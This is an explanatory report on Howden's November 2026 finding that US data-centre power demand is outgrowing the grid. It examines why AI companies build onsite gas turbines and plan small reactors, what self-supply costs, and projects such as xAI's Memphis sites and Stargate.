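# Howden's November 2026 report on AI companies paying for their own gas turbines and small modular reactors

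## Howden's report and the terms needed to read it

In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden reported that power demand from data centres in the United States has grown about ten times as fast as the electricity grid since 2000. Data centres are buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Many of their operators are now paying for their own generation, mainly gas turbines, with small nuclear reactors to follow. *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026) reports that Howden also found that power constraints lengthen the time it takes to build a data centre by up to 72 months and open gaps in insurance cover.

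### The broker and its interest

Howden the broker is a different company from Howden the engineering firm, which makes industrial fans and compressors. The two are easy to confuse here because the engineering firm sells machinery to power stations.

An insurance broker acts for the buyer. It works out what could go wrong with a project, designs a set of policies, and persuades insurers to take on the risk, usually in return for a commission or a fee. The insurers, not the broker, pay for any covered losses. Howden's *Data centre insurance*, a page aimed at prospective clients, describes the company as one of the world's ten largest brokers and the third-biggest source of business for the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The page advertises policy limits of up to $5 billion for data centres and lists a $1.6 billion insurance programme for a very large data centre in the southern United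 States among its team's recent work.

New risks therefore bring Howden new business. A data centre that builds its own power station, instead of buying all its power from a utility, needs cover for the station's construction, its machinery and any pollution, and Howden arranges all of these. Howden competes for this business with rivals including Aon. Insurance Post's *Aon expands data centre insurance offering as premiums set to soar* cites an S&P Global Ratings estimate that new data centre premiums could reach $10 billion in 2026.

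Howden can earn money whether a data centre or a utility owns the next gas plant, so its commercial interest is not only in self-supply, meaning electricity from generation that the data centre or a partner builds for it. Howden says that its brokers oversee 275,000 megawatts of generation and storage capacity worldwide. Stuart Adam, who heads its US natural resources business and has spoken publicly about the research, has worked for the utility groups NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy. Howden benefits in both cases when clients feel under-insured, so its statements about gaps in cover need more caution than its growth rates, which others can check against public data. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Howden has played down its most dramatic number and considers it unlikely that data centres will have to find as much as 58% of their power outside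 the grid by 2030.

### The "supercycle" research

The November figures seem to be part of work that Howden began publicising in September under the title *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle* (a supercycle is an unusually long investment boom). Lisay's article, published in the trade publication Insurance Business on 12 November, carries the keyword "Howden data center supercycle report". It is unclear whether Howden put the power figures in a new document or added them to the September one, and where it got its grid data. Ten days later, Arshad credited the analysis to Howden but linked to Insurance Business for it, so the two articles don't independently confirm the numbers.

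More is on record about Howden's September work, which compared a map of working US data centres with severe weather records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and climate agency. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that tornadoes and hailstorms had struck data centre sites in 155 locations over ten years, and that 20 of those locations accounted for around 80% of the floor space hit. Some of that concentration must reflect where the data centres are, but it still matters to insurers, because an insurer covering several neighbouring sites can face claims on all of them at once.

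The data centres in those 20 places bring in about $16 billion of revenue a year, according to Howden's analysis of figures from 451 Research, part of the data company S&P Global. Willard (2026), in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*, reported that Howden also used the clustering to argue that investors could take on some of the risk through insurance-linked securities, which are investments that lose money when a specified disaster happens.

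The other September finding concerned war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

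Neither finding was about electricity supply, but Adam told Rosanes that developers often choose storm-prone sites because they offer power and space. FM, a property insurer, calculated separately that 64% of the US data centre capacity under construction in 2026 lies outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia. The November report covers the power shortage that is helping to push developers away from those hubs.

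### Capacity and consumption

In coverage of the subject, "power" can mean either of two quantities. Most misreadings of Howden's finding come from confusing the two or from mistaking a growth rate for an amount.

Capacity is the most power that a plant, or a whole grid, can produce at one moment, measured in watts. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a thousand kilowatts a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts a gigawatt (GW). Consumption is the energy customers use over a period, measured in units of power multiplied by time, such as kilowatt-hours. McKinsey (2025) puts the average household's draw at about two kilowatts, which comes to 48 kilowatt-hours over a day. A data centre of 10 MW, an ordinary size until recently, draws as much power as 5,000 such households and consumes 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) if it runs at that level all day.

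National and world totals are in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a million megawatt-hours, and one gigawatt (GW) running continuously for a year supplies 8.76 TWh. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the world's data centre consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, equivalent to a constant draw of about 55 GW rising to about 108 GW. S&P Global (2026) states demand directly in gigawatts, with Texas's data centres on course for 13.5 GW in 2026.

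A data centre's share of a grid can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured against capacity or consumption. Suppose a small grid's plants can produce 100 MW, but its customers use only 40 MW on average, because demand falls at night and in mild weather and the spare plants are kept for the hottest afternoon of the year. If one of those customers is a data centre drawing a steady 5 MW, it uses 5% of the grid's capacity and accounts for 12.5% of its consumption.

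Howden puts data centres' share of grid capacity in 2025 at 5%, which is not comparable to a share of electricity used. Arshad follows this figure directly with a projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that data centres could use as much as 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, and says consumption tells "the same story". The direction is the same, but the percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

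The tenfold figure compares 19% average yearly growth in power to data centres with 2% growth in grid capacity, so it does not by itself measure how much power is missing. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* presented it as an amount, saying that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times", which is impossible for machines that are already running. On the imaginary grid, one year at Howden's rates would take the data centre from 5 MW to 5.95 MW and the grid from 100 MW to 102 MW, so the grid would have added about twice as much as the data centre. The gap becomes serious because growth compounds. By the sixth year, the data centre would need more extra power each year than the whole grid was adding, leaving no new capacity for anyone else.

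### Why a grid connection takes years

Like a factory, a data centre normally gets its electricity from distant power stations. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power to a substation near the site, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes through the utility's meter into the building. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup if the supply fails, and are otherwise almost unused.

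The existing lines may well have enough capacity for a small site. According to Oxford Economics, an average data centre draws 5 to 10 MW, and a "hyperscale" one, the kind that the largest technology companies build, draws more than 100 MW. At McKinsey's household rate, 100 MW is equivalent to connecting 50,000 homes at a single point on the network. Grid connections and nearby substations are therefore near the top of developers' checklists when they look for land.

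The work of joining the grid is called interconnection. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, advises the parties to a data centre contract to settle in advance who is responsible for the following:

- the application to the utility
- the interconnection studies, in which engineers work out whether the network could carry the new load safely
- deposits
- easements, which are rights to run lines across other people's land
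- transmission work away from the site

Much of this has to happen in order. Nobody knows which lines need strengthening until the studies are complete, and a study may have to assume that other projects in the queue will go ahead. Then someone has to obtain the equipment, but substations, transformers and power lines are all in short supply, according to the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives typical lead times of one to three years for large transformers alone.

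Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, gave Fortune two explanations for the slowness, both of which Arshad reports. The first is that a grid has thousands of parts that must work together, so adding to it takes careful study. The second is that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after about 25 years in which demand for power hardly grew. Practice could in principle fix the second problem, but the first would exist under any management.

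Estimates of the wait vary partly because they measure different things. The property company JLL puts the average wait for a connection in the main data centre markets at more than four years. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) gives a maximum of seven years for a connection. Howden's 72 months is also a maximum, but for the delay that power constraints add to construction. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm, told Arshad that developers are counting on one to two years, which is shorter than any of these figures, and that around 50% to 60% of projects will probably overrun this.

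### Behind the meter, off-grid and bridge power

Self-supply lets AI companies avoid the wait. The industry calls it "bring your own power", a term that covers several arrangements with different risks.

A data centre that needs 100 MW but can get only 40 MW from its utility might install gas turbines on its own land to produce the other 60 MW. Those turbines are behind the meter, meaning they are on the customer's side of the utility meter and their output reaches the computers without crossing the public grid. The site is not off-grid, because it still has a working grid connection. If the utility could supply nothing and the site had no working connection, the turbines would have to produce all 100 MW, and the site would be off-grid as well as behind the meter. It would then need spare generators, because it could not draw on the grid when a turbine broke down.

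The COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper from the University of Texas, distinguishes these cases, comparing grid-connected, isolated and behind-the-meter systems. Other sources use terms more loosely. Wood Mackenzie's *The big bet on around-the-meter generation* uses "around-the-meter" for everything from a fully off-grid supply to plants at nearby points on the network that can connect sooner. News reports often write "off the grid" for any power that does not come from a utility. Howden's 58%, for example, is a share of the electricity, and a data centre could get that share from its own turbines while staying connected for the remaining 42%.

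Bridge power is onsite generation meant to run only until the grid connection is ready. The owner might then sell the machines, move them to the next site or keep them as backup. The same turbine can be bridge power in one company's plan and a permanent supply in another's, and plans change. Rabobank counts more than 130 GW of proposed behind-the-meter capacity across the United States, and leaves open whether it will be a temporary bridge or the start of a parallel power system. Some of that capacity will never be built.

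A power purchase agreement is easy to mistake for self-supply. In such an agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's electricity over many years, usually paying nothing until the plant runs. The plant may be far away and feed the public grid, in which case the data centre still needs a grid connection.

### The two machines

A gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot exhaust to turn blades that drive a generator. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), gas turbines range from heavy-duty machines of more than 600 MW each to smaller "aeroderivatives", which are based on aircraft engines and are less efficient but quicker to install.

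A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor, usually of up to about 300 MW, designed to be built mostly from factory-made parts, with less work on site. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that SMRs have not yet been deployed commercially at scale, and Tom's Hardware expects the earliest to enter service in the 2030s.

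## Which firms, projects and sums are named

Howden's November findings on power are known from press reports, which give no safe basis for saying that Howden named any particular company's turbine order or reactor deal. The main figures that reporters attribute to Howden are growth rates, percentages, gigawatts and months of delay, not sums of money. The articles mix these figures with material from banks, universities and election coverage, so readers could easily attribute that material to Howden by mistake.

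### Who is buying, according to each account

Lisay's summary of the Howden report names no buyer, machine or price. According to the summary, Howden finds that the mismatch between demand and the grid is "pushing operators toward on-site generation", which supports a general claim about how the industry is behaving. The "operators" could be large technology companies or property companies that rent space to them, and "on-site generation" includes piston engines, fuel cells and solar panels as well as turbines.

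TechRadar was more specific in an article published the same day, writing in its headline that "AI companies" are "funneling millions into gas turbine generators and modular nuclear reactors". Howden may well have discussed both machines, but an AI company does not always operate them itself. If it rents space in a building whose landlord buys the turbines, the landlord takes on the debt and the AI company pays through its rent, perhaps under a lease that ends long before the turbines wear out.

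Arshad, writing ten days later, refers to "Big Tech", and the article's summary mentions gas plants but not reactors. Arshad adds that some states now require companies to supply their own power. This requirement weakens the link between these purchases and Howden's finding, because a company that installs turbines to comply with the law might have preferred to wait for the grid.

The sums of money in Arshad's article come from other sources. Citigroup expects the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure to pass $2.8 trillion by the end of 2029. A study from Brookings, a research institute, estimates US investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion. Arshad gives both as estimates of the whole AI buildout, of which power generation is one part. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that the growth of data centres led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure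 costs across four grids in 2025, and that data centres paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38%. These figures cover the shared grid, so they don't show what companies spend on their own plants.

Both outlets also connect the story to the US midterm elections of 3 November. TechRadar suggests that the new Democratic majorities in Congress may hinder the Trump administration's attempts to exempt polluting power sources from environmental controls. Arshad, citing Al Jazeera, reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Neither outlet attributes these points to Howden.

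Howden's sales page does list projects with sums attached, but without the clients' names. Besides the $1.6 billion insurance programme in the southern United States, it includes:

- a $1.5 billion programme for a very large shared data centre in the south of England
- insurance and risk management plans for a $1 billion data centre in Japan
- a programme for a contractor doing $100 million of electrical and mechanical work in Spain

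None of these entries mentions a turbine or a reactor. The size of an insurance programme normally reflects the value of the property or the most that insurers could have to pay, so it is far larger than the premium. Howden notes that its staff may have gained some of this experience at other employers.

Other companies' announcements do name the parties to deals. Marelli Motori, an Italian manufacturer of motors and generators, has publicised two deals by Bergen Engines, a Norwegian company in the same group. One is an agreement for about 750 MW with Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, and the other is a set of orders for more than 500 MW from Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company that now also sells power. The headlines give no prices. Bergen makes piston engines, so neither deal is a turbine purchase, and there is no reason to credit either to Howden. Liberty is buying the engines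 to provide power services to data centres, so the order may not name the AI company that ends up using the electricity.

*Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, provides better separate evidence for the general trend, at least for gas. Published the day before Lisay's article, it found that developers were responding to grid delays by planning their own gas-fired plants, many as a temporary measure. If developers built and ran every such plant announced in the United States, the extra emissions would equal 10% of what the country's power sector emitted in 2025. That figure includes plants that nobody has yet paid for.

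The table shows where each claim comes from.

| Buyer or project | Technology | Sum or size | Reported by | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre "operators" | On-site generation | None in the summary | Lisay | Howden |
| "AI companies" | Gas turbines and modular reactors | "Millions" | TechRadar | TechRadar's headline |
| "Big Tech" | Gas plants | None in the summary | Arshad | Fortune's summary |
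| Big Tech's AI infrastructure | All kinds | More than $2.8 trillion through 2029 | Arshad | Citigroup |
| US investment in the AI buildout | All kinds | $10.3 trillion, 2025 to 2032 | Arshad | Brookings |
| Unnamed data centre, southern US | Power source not stated | $1.6 billion insurance programme | Howden | Howden's sales page |
| Crusoe | Piston engines from Bergen | About 750 MW, no price | Marelli Motori | The manufacturer |
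| Liberty Energy | Piston engines from Bergen | More than 500 MW, no price | Marelli Motori | The manufacturer |

### How the tenfold figure changed

Howden gives growth rates of 19% a year for power to data centres and 2% for grid capacity, a ratio of 9.5, or roughly ten. Lisay's summary that demand is "outpacing grid growth tenfold" is therefore accurate. A careful reader can still take the headline's shorter version, "outpacing the grid tenfold", as a comparison of growth rates.

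TechRadar's headline is similar. TechRadar misstates the figure as an amount in its summary and again in its opening sentence, where it describes demand as "outstripping current capacity by ten times". Arshad avoids the error, writing that data centre power use is growing ten times faster than the system that supplies it.

Howden itself estimates that data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Demand of ten times capacity would be 200 times that amount, so the error is large.

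The statement that data centre demand has grown "ten times as fast" as the grid is right only as a comparison of yearly rates, not of total growth. If both rates compounded from 2000 to 2025, power to data centres would have multiplied by about 77, while the grid would have grown by 64%. The true increase in data centre power may be smaller, because Howden's 19% could be a simple average of the yearly rates, which overstates the total when growth is uneven. For example, demand that doubles one year and halves the next has an average growth rate of 25% a year but ends where it started.

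In Howden's figures, data centres use a small but quickly rising share of the grid's power. That is a serious problem, but the figures don't settle whether the remedy is more private power stations or faster grid connections. If demand were ten times supply, no realistic expansion of the grid could help, and data centres would have to generate nearly all their own power.

### "Millions", and a halt by 2030

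TechRadar's headline gives no source for the "millions". If the word describes what each company spends, it is accurate but uninformative. If it describes the industry's total, it is far too low, because that total must run to billions. Spread over the 130 GW of behind-the-meter proposals in Rabobank's count, even $999 million comes to less than $8 a kilowatt. If developers built only a tenth of that capacity, enough generation for McKinsey's average household would still cost only about $150, less than the price of a small portable generator.

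Citigroup projects that Big Tech will spend $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure. If that covers the four years from 2026 to 2029, the average is $700 billion a year, or almost $2 billion a day. The most that "millions" could mean, just under $1 billion, is about half a day's spending. An expensive power plant can therefore be a small part of a project's budget, and it may pay for itself if it lets the rest of the project start earning sooner. BloombergNEF likewise attributes developers' interest in gas to the "huge financial rewards" of getting data centres running quickly.

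The headline also warns that the power shortage could bring the AI boom "to a grinding halt by 2030". TechRadar's summary describes a possible collapse if no new power sources come online. The year probably comes from Howden, since Arshad credits it with an estimate of how much off-grid power data centres might need by 2030, but does not attribute a forecast of collapse to it. A construction delay of 72 months, the longest Howden describes, could ruin a project without shutting down data centres that are already running.

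The headline's two halves are also hard to reconcile, because a turbine ordered now may arrive too late to prevent a shortage in 2030. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reports that new orders face delivery in 2032. Companies that ordered earlier, or that can use smaller machines, may get theirs sooner. Robb reports that others are turning to packaged boilers, which arrive assembled and produce steam to drive a steam turbine, so a news report of a turbine purchase doesn't always refer to a gas turbine.

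### What "spending" can mean

A company can be said to spend money on turbines or reactors when it buys or rents equipment, takes a stake in a developer, prepays for electricity, or promises to buy electricity later. These arrangements commit it to very different amounts. A hypothetical 100 MW gas plant costs $200 million to build, including $80 million for the turbines, and sells electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. These are round numbers, not market prices.

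Companies often buy a plant in stages. According to WTW's *Powering AI data centers* (2025), a page from another insurance broker, power buyers have begun to buy or reserve turbines first and then invite contractors to bid to build the plant around them. If the manufacturer asks for a 10% deposit, a company could reserve its $80 million of turbines for $8 million. It would still need a site, a builder, a gas supply and another $192 million.

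Renting costs less at the start, which suits bridge power, but the company has to return the machines at the end. A company can also have someone else own and run the plant, and pay only for the electricity. *Energy & Power*, by Lockton, a third broker, forecasts that many data centres that cannot get enough power from the grid will buy it behind the meter, often from separate providers backed by private equity. The provider then raises the $200 million, and the data centre records electricity bills in its accounts.

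Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes a utility version of this, set out in a Bank of America note. A company affiliated with a utility owns and finances power plants for a particular customer. It sells the electricity to the utility, which sells it on to the data centre. The aim is to keep the utility's other customers from paying for the plant if the project fails. The affiliate could announce its construction spending, the utility its purchase contract, and the data centre its supply contract, so someone who lists these announcements carelessly would count the same plant three times.

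A company that takes a stake in a developer buys shares in it, but doesn't necessarily get a right to any electricity. The developer may spend the money on design work, licensing or salaries. This matters most for reactors, where a company may invest years before there is a plant. With prepayment, the buyer pays for electricity before the plant can deliver it. The developer can use the cash for construction, but if the plant is never finished, the buyer may struggle to get its money back.

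A power purchase agreement, which is a promise to buy future power, can produce the largest headline figure for the smallest immediate payment. The imaginary plant would generate 876,000 MWh a year if it ran continuously. A 15-year agreement to buy all of that electricity would be worth about $1.05 billion. This is more than five times the cost of building the plant, partly because the price of electricity also has to cover fuel and maintenance.

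| Arrangement for the imaginary plant | Sum in the announcement | Paid before any power flows | What the company has if the plant never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving the turbines | $80 million | $8 million | A place in the queue, which it may be able to sell |
| Building the whole plant | $200 million | $200 million | Equipment and a site |
| Renting turbines for three years at $25 million a year | $75 million | Little or nothing | No equipment of its own |
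| Buying a small stake in a developer | $20 million | $20 million | Shares, possibly worthless |
| Prepaying for some of the power | $50 million | $50 million | A claim against the developer |
| Promising to buy all the power for 15 years | $1.05 billion | Usually nothing | Nothing, but it has lost no money |

Totals in gigawatts have the same weakness. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers had contracted 135 GW of clean energy capacity, 70% of it in the previous two years. Rabobank's similar total of 130 GW covers proposed behind-the-meter plants, while S&P Global's covers contracts for clean power, much of which may reach customers through the public grid. Neither total measures the capacity of plants that companies have paid for.

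## The case for onsite gas turbines

The companies favour gas mostly because it lets them open sooner. A data centre takes one or two years to build, but a grid connection can take five or more, so a developer that waits for its utility may go without income for three years after the building is ready. A data centre full of modern chips earns so much in that time that even very expensive electricity is worth buying.

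Data centres can be built faster than some grids can supply them with power. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and their power supplies, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings of a campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in September 2024. The first 200 MW was running a year later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, took four months to open its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the Memphis sites, compares those four months with waits of more than five years for grid power in Virginia and on PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic.

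Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in the SemiAnalysis study *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe developers who fear a long wait for a grid connection and so apply to several utilities at once, which lengthens the wait for everyone. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, 68% of them from applicants who did not control the land they meant to build on. A developer that does control its site can do little to shorten the queue, but it can leave the queue by generating its own power. Until recently hardly any did. In December 2025, according to the same study, every major AI cluster outside Musk's companies still ran on grid power, which the owners of the newest clusters had secured in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

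### From the pipeline to the computers

An onsite plant needs a continuous supply of gas, which in practice means a large pipeline, and the data centre may not have one. xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, has only a small domestic gas line. Its turbines stand on the site of a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and send electricity to the computers through medium-voltage lines.

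The gas drives turbines or piston engines. The table gives Pandey and colleagues' figures for the machines that data centres mostly buy, as of December 2025. The prices cover the whole installation.

| Machine | Output of one unit | Time from cold to full output | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 5 to 10 minutes | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months |
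| Industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | About 20 minutes | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months |
| Piston engine | 3 to 20 MW | About 10 minutes | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months |

All of these turbines waste a good deal of fuel in their simplest form. A combined-cycle plant is 50% to 80% more efficient because it uses a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. But a large one takes about two years to build once the turbines have arrived, so developers in a hurry accept the higher gas bills of the simpler design.

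The plant then has to meet demand that changes faster than any engine can adjust. When an AI model is in training, thousands of chips compute and pause in unison, so demand can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second. A public grid spreads such swings over many generators. On a small private system, a sudden rise in demand slows the generators, and if the current's frequency moves too far from 60 cycles a second, circuit breakers disconnect the equipment. Developers therefore put a buffer between the generators and the computers. Batteries respond almost at once, while flywheels, which are heavy spinning wheels, can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds. xAI has 119 of Tesla's Megapack batteries at its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, and Cleanview estimates that they can deliver about 120 MW.

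The buffers don't fully solve the problem. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that swings in power demand were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Lithium-ion batteries have a short useful life in this role, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. Based on satellite tracking, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that many onsite gas projects are still at an early stage. It lists the swings as one of their key challenges.

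The last step, if it comes, is a grid connection. The owner can then keep the turbines as backup instead of buying diesel generators. Colossus 1 has done this with 12 of the 35 turbines it had at its peak, now that the site has 300 MW of grid power by Cleanview's estimate. Its history also suggests that the wait for grid power can be shorter than developers fear. The first mobile generators arrived in June 2024, and the local utility was supplying 150 MW by May 2025.

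### Spare machines

A data centre that needs a constant 100 MW can run on four 25 MW turbines, but it loses a quarter of its power if one breaks down. A fifth turbine covers a breakdown, and a sixth covers a breakdown while another turbine is out for maintenance. Engineers call these arrangements N+1 and N+1+1, where N is the number of turbines needed to carry the load.

Suppose each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. A site with only the four turbines it needs for 100 MW would have full power about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With two spares, it would have full power whenever no more than two of the six turbines are out, which is 99.8% of the time. The costs below use the aeroderivative prices given above.

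| Turbines | Total capacity | Time with a full 100 MW | Hours a year below 100 MW | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 MW | 81.5% | 1,625 | $170 million to $200 million |
| 5 | 125 MW | 97.7% | 198 | $213 million to $250 million |
| 6 | 150 MW | 99.78% | 20 | $255 million to $300 million |
| 7 | 175 MW | 99.98% | 2 | $298 million to $350 million |

The US grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time over the past ten years, which means about six hours a year without it. On these assumptions, the owner would need seven turbines to be more reliable than the grid, and would have to pay for 75% more capacity than the computers use. Smaller machines reduce the excess. Twenty-six piston engines of 5 MW each, or 130 MW in all, would be about as reliable as the seven turbines, but the owner would have far more machines to service.

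A spare also has to take over in time. An aeroderivative turbine needs up to ten minutes to start from cold, and a battery holding a little over 4 MWh could supply 25 MW for that long. Alternatively, five turbines could each run at 80% of full output, so that four could go to full output if the fifth failed. Turbines burn more gas per unit of electricity when they run below full power, though piston engines lose less efficiency this way.

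How many spare turbines a site needs depends on its work, and experts disagree about how many are needed for training. Pandey and colleagues argue that a training cluster can manage with few, because large groups of chips break down often anyway. Tony Lenoir of 451 Research told an S&P Global webinar in June 2026 that a power cut generally forces a training job to start from the beginning. That seems too strong, since developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one. Saved copies don't protect a data centre that answers customers' requests around the clock from interruptions to its service.

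### The price of power and the value of a year

S&P Global reported after the same webinar that onsite power now costs about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, including spare machines and local network equipment. That is at least twice what a large customer typically pays a utility, and 30% to 50% more than onsite power cost two years ago.

A constant 100 MW load uses 876,000 MWh a year, which would cost about $145 million to self-supply at $165 per megawatt-hour. Grid power would cost at most half of that, so self-supply adds at least $72 million a year. The gap could well be wider where electricity is cheap. If the utility charged $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra cost would be $92 million.

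Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. Opening a 100 MW site a year early would bring in $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and the extra $72 million for electricity would equal 6% to 7% of that revenue. Cleanview gives the same revenue range in its report on self-supply, but the match is too exact to count as separate confirmation.

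Anthropic's contract with xAI provides a better check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing at the two Colossus sites. In May 2026 the sites had about 1.8 GW of onsite and grid capacity between them. If Anthropic were using all of it, the payments would come to more than $8 million per megawatt a year. It is presumably using much less, so the true rate is probably higher. But either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so three years of such income isn't certain.

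Most of that revenue has to pay for the chips, though. If a 100 MW data centre on grid power kept 20% of its revenue as profit, a year's head start would be worth $200 million to $240 million. The extra cost of gas would use that up in about three years. On these figures, a turbine that saves a year of waiting is a good investment if the data centre then switches to the grid, but not if the turbine runs for ten years. S&P Global reports that most analysts expect data centres to use onsite power only until the grid can supply them.

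The argument is strongest for a company that already owns its chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $9.1 billion by the time it had 239 MW of computing equipment, or $38 million per megawatt. If only half of that paid for equipment that becomes worthless in five years, 100 MW of idle equipment would lose $380 million of value a year, about five times the extra cost of gas power. A company that can delay its chip order until its grid connection is nearly ready avoids most of this loss, but it still loses customers to faster rivals.

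### Memphis, Abilene and Shackelford County

Howden is not known to have mentioned any of the three projects described here. The details come from permits, company filings, satellite images and trade research.

xAI's Southaven plant is the best documented. The company arrived in summer 2025 with 18 mobile turbines. By mid-May 2026 Cleanview could count about 59 in satellite images, with a total capacity of around 1.3 GW, and Colossus 2 had no utility power at all. xAI's main supplier is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines. SpaceX has also been buying its own. In papers for its stock market listing, it disclosed an agreement in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and orders for another $925 million of turbines through 2029. Anthropic's payments would cover both sums in less than two and a half months.

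The mobile turbines are bridge power, and at Southaven another gas plant is due to replace them. In *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, a statement on xAI's website, SpaceXSI promises to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as 41 permanent ones, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, take over. The permanent turbines come from ProEnergy and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. xAI has also ordered five much larger turbines, totalling 1.9 GW, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility.

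Crusoe's Abilene campus belongs to Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Cleanview found 360 MW of onsite gas capacity in the permit documents. Pandey and colleagues describe the plant as five aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova and five industrial ones from Solar Turbines, which fits that total. S&P Global instead lists ten 30 MW machines, all from GE Vernova. At Pandey and colleagues' prices, 360 MW would cost between $540 million and $720 million.

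The Abilene data centre is not off-grid, but it is less clear what its turbines are for. S&P Global calls them a primary source of power. Crusoe has said that the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid, and Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* quotes the company describing the GE Vernova turbines as "backup power for the data halls". Both accounts could be true at different times, since Pandey and colleagues describe Abilene as a bridge power site whose turbines will become backup.

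The rest of the Stargate programme has not matched Abilene's quick start. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, but Cleanview concluded in June 2026 that the programme's data centres were taking longer and costing more than its competitors'. The power plants may not be the cause, but they evidently weren't enough to keep Stargate ahead.

The third project is Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Thomas (2026), writing in Cleanview's newsletter, reports that the power company VoltaGrid received a permit on 19 November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. An earlier permit covered only 709 MW. These are piston engines, so Frontier is an example of onsite gas but not of turbines. At the prices given above, the 620 engines would cost $4.4 billion to $5.2 billion.

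Frontier's many small engines also create a lot of maintenance work. Pandey and colleagues assume that each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours. If all 620 ran continuously, VoltaGrid's staff would have to do about 2,700 services a year, or more than 50 a week.

Companies that held back at first have now joined in. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft has signed deals for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity in 2026, and that Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County.

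### Waiting for turbines

Self-supply saves time only if the turbines arrive before the grid connection. Foley & Lardner gives typical waits of two to four years for large turbines, with order books that often run to 2028 or 2030. JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection at just over four years, so a developer that waits three years for a turbine saves little more than a year.

Manufacturers have reasons not to expand faster. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, at the height of an earlier boom, but less than 10 GW a year at its low point between 2017 and 2022. Its successor, GE Vernova, now plans to raise output to 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. In the West, four firms make most turbine blades, which need special nickel alloys and very precise machining. Those firms also supply jet engine makers, and could lose heavily if they built new plants and the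 AI boom then ended.

Developers have responded by using whatever equipment they can get. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes generators on truck trailers and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships. Some developers have bought used machines, which can arrive in under a year. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building a plant for Meta from three models of turbine and a set of piston engines. Its 30 machines have a combined capacity of 306 MW and serve a load of 200 MW. The mixture makes maintenance harder, and Pandey and colleagues take it as a sign that Williams put speed first.

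These methods work for the companies that adopt them first. xAI alone accounts for about 67% of Solaris's order book, so a developer copying its approach now will find far fewer turbines to rent. Piston engines are more realistic for latecomers because manufacturers can deliver them in 15 to 24 months, though medium-speed engines, the larger kind, can take another ten months to install.

### Gas supply and price

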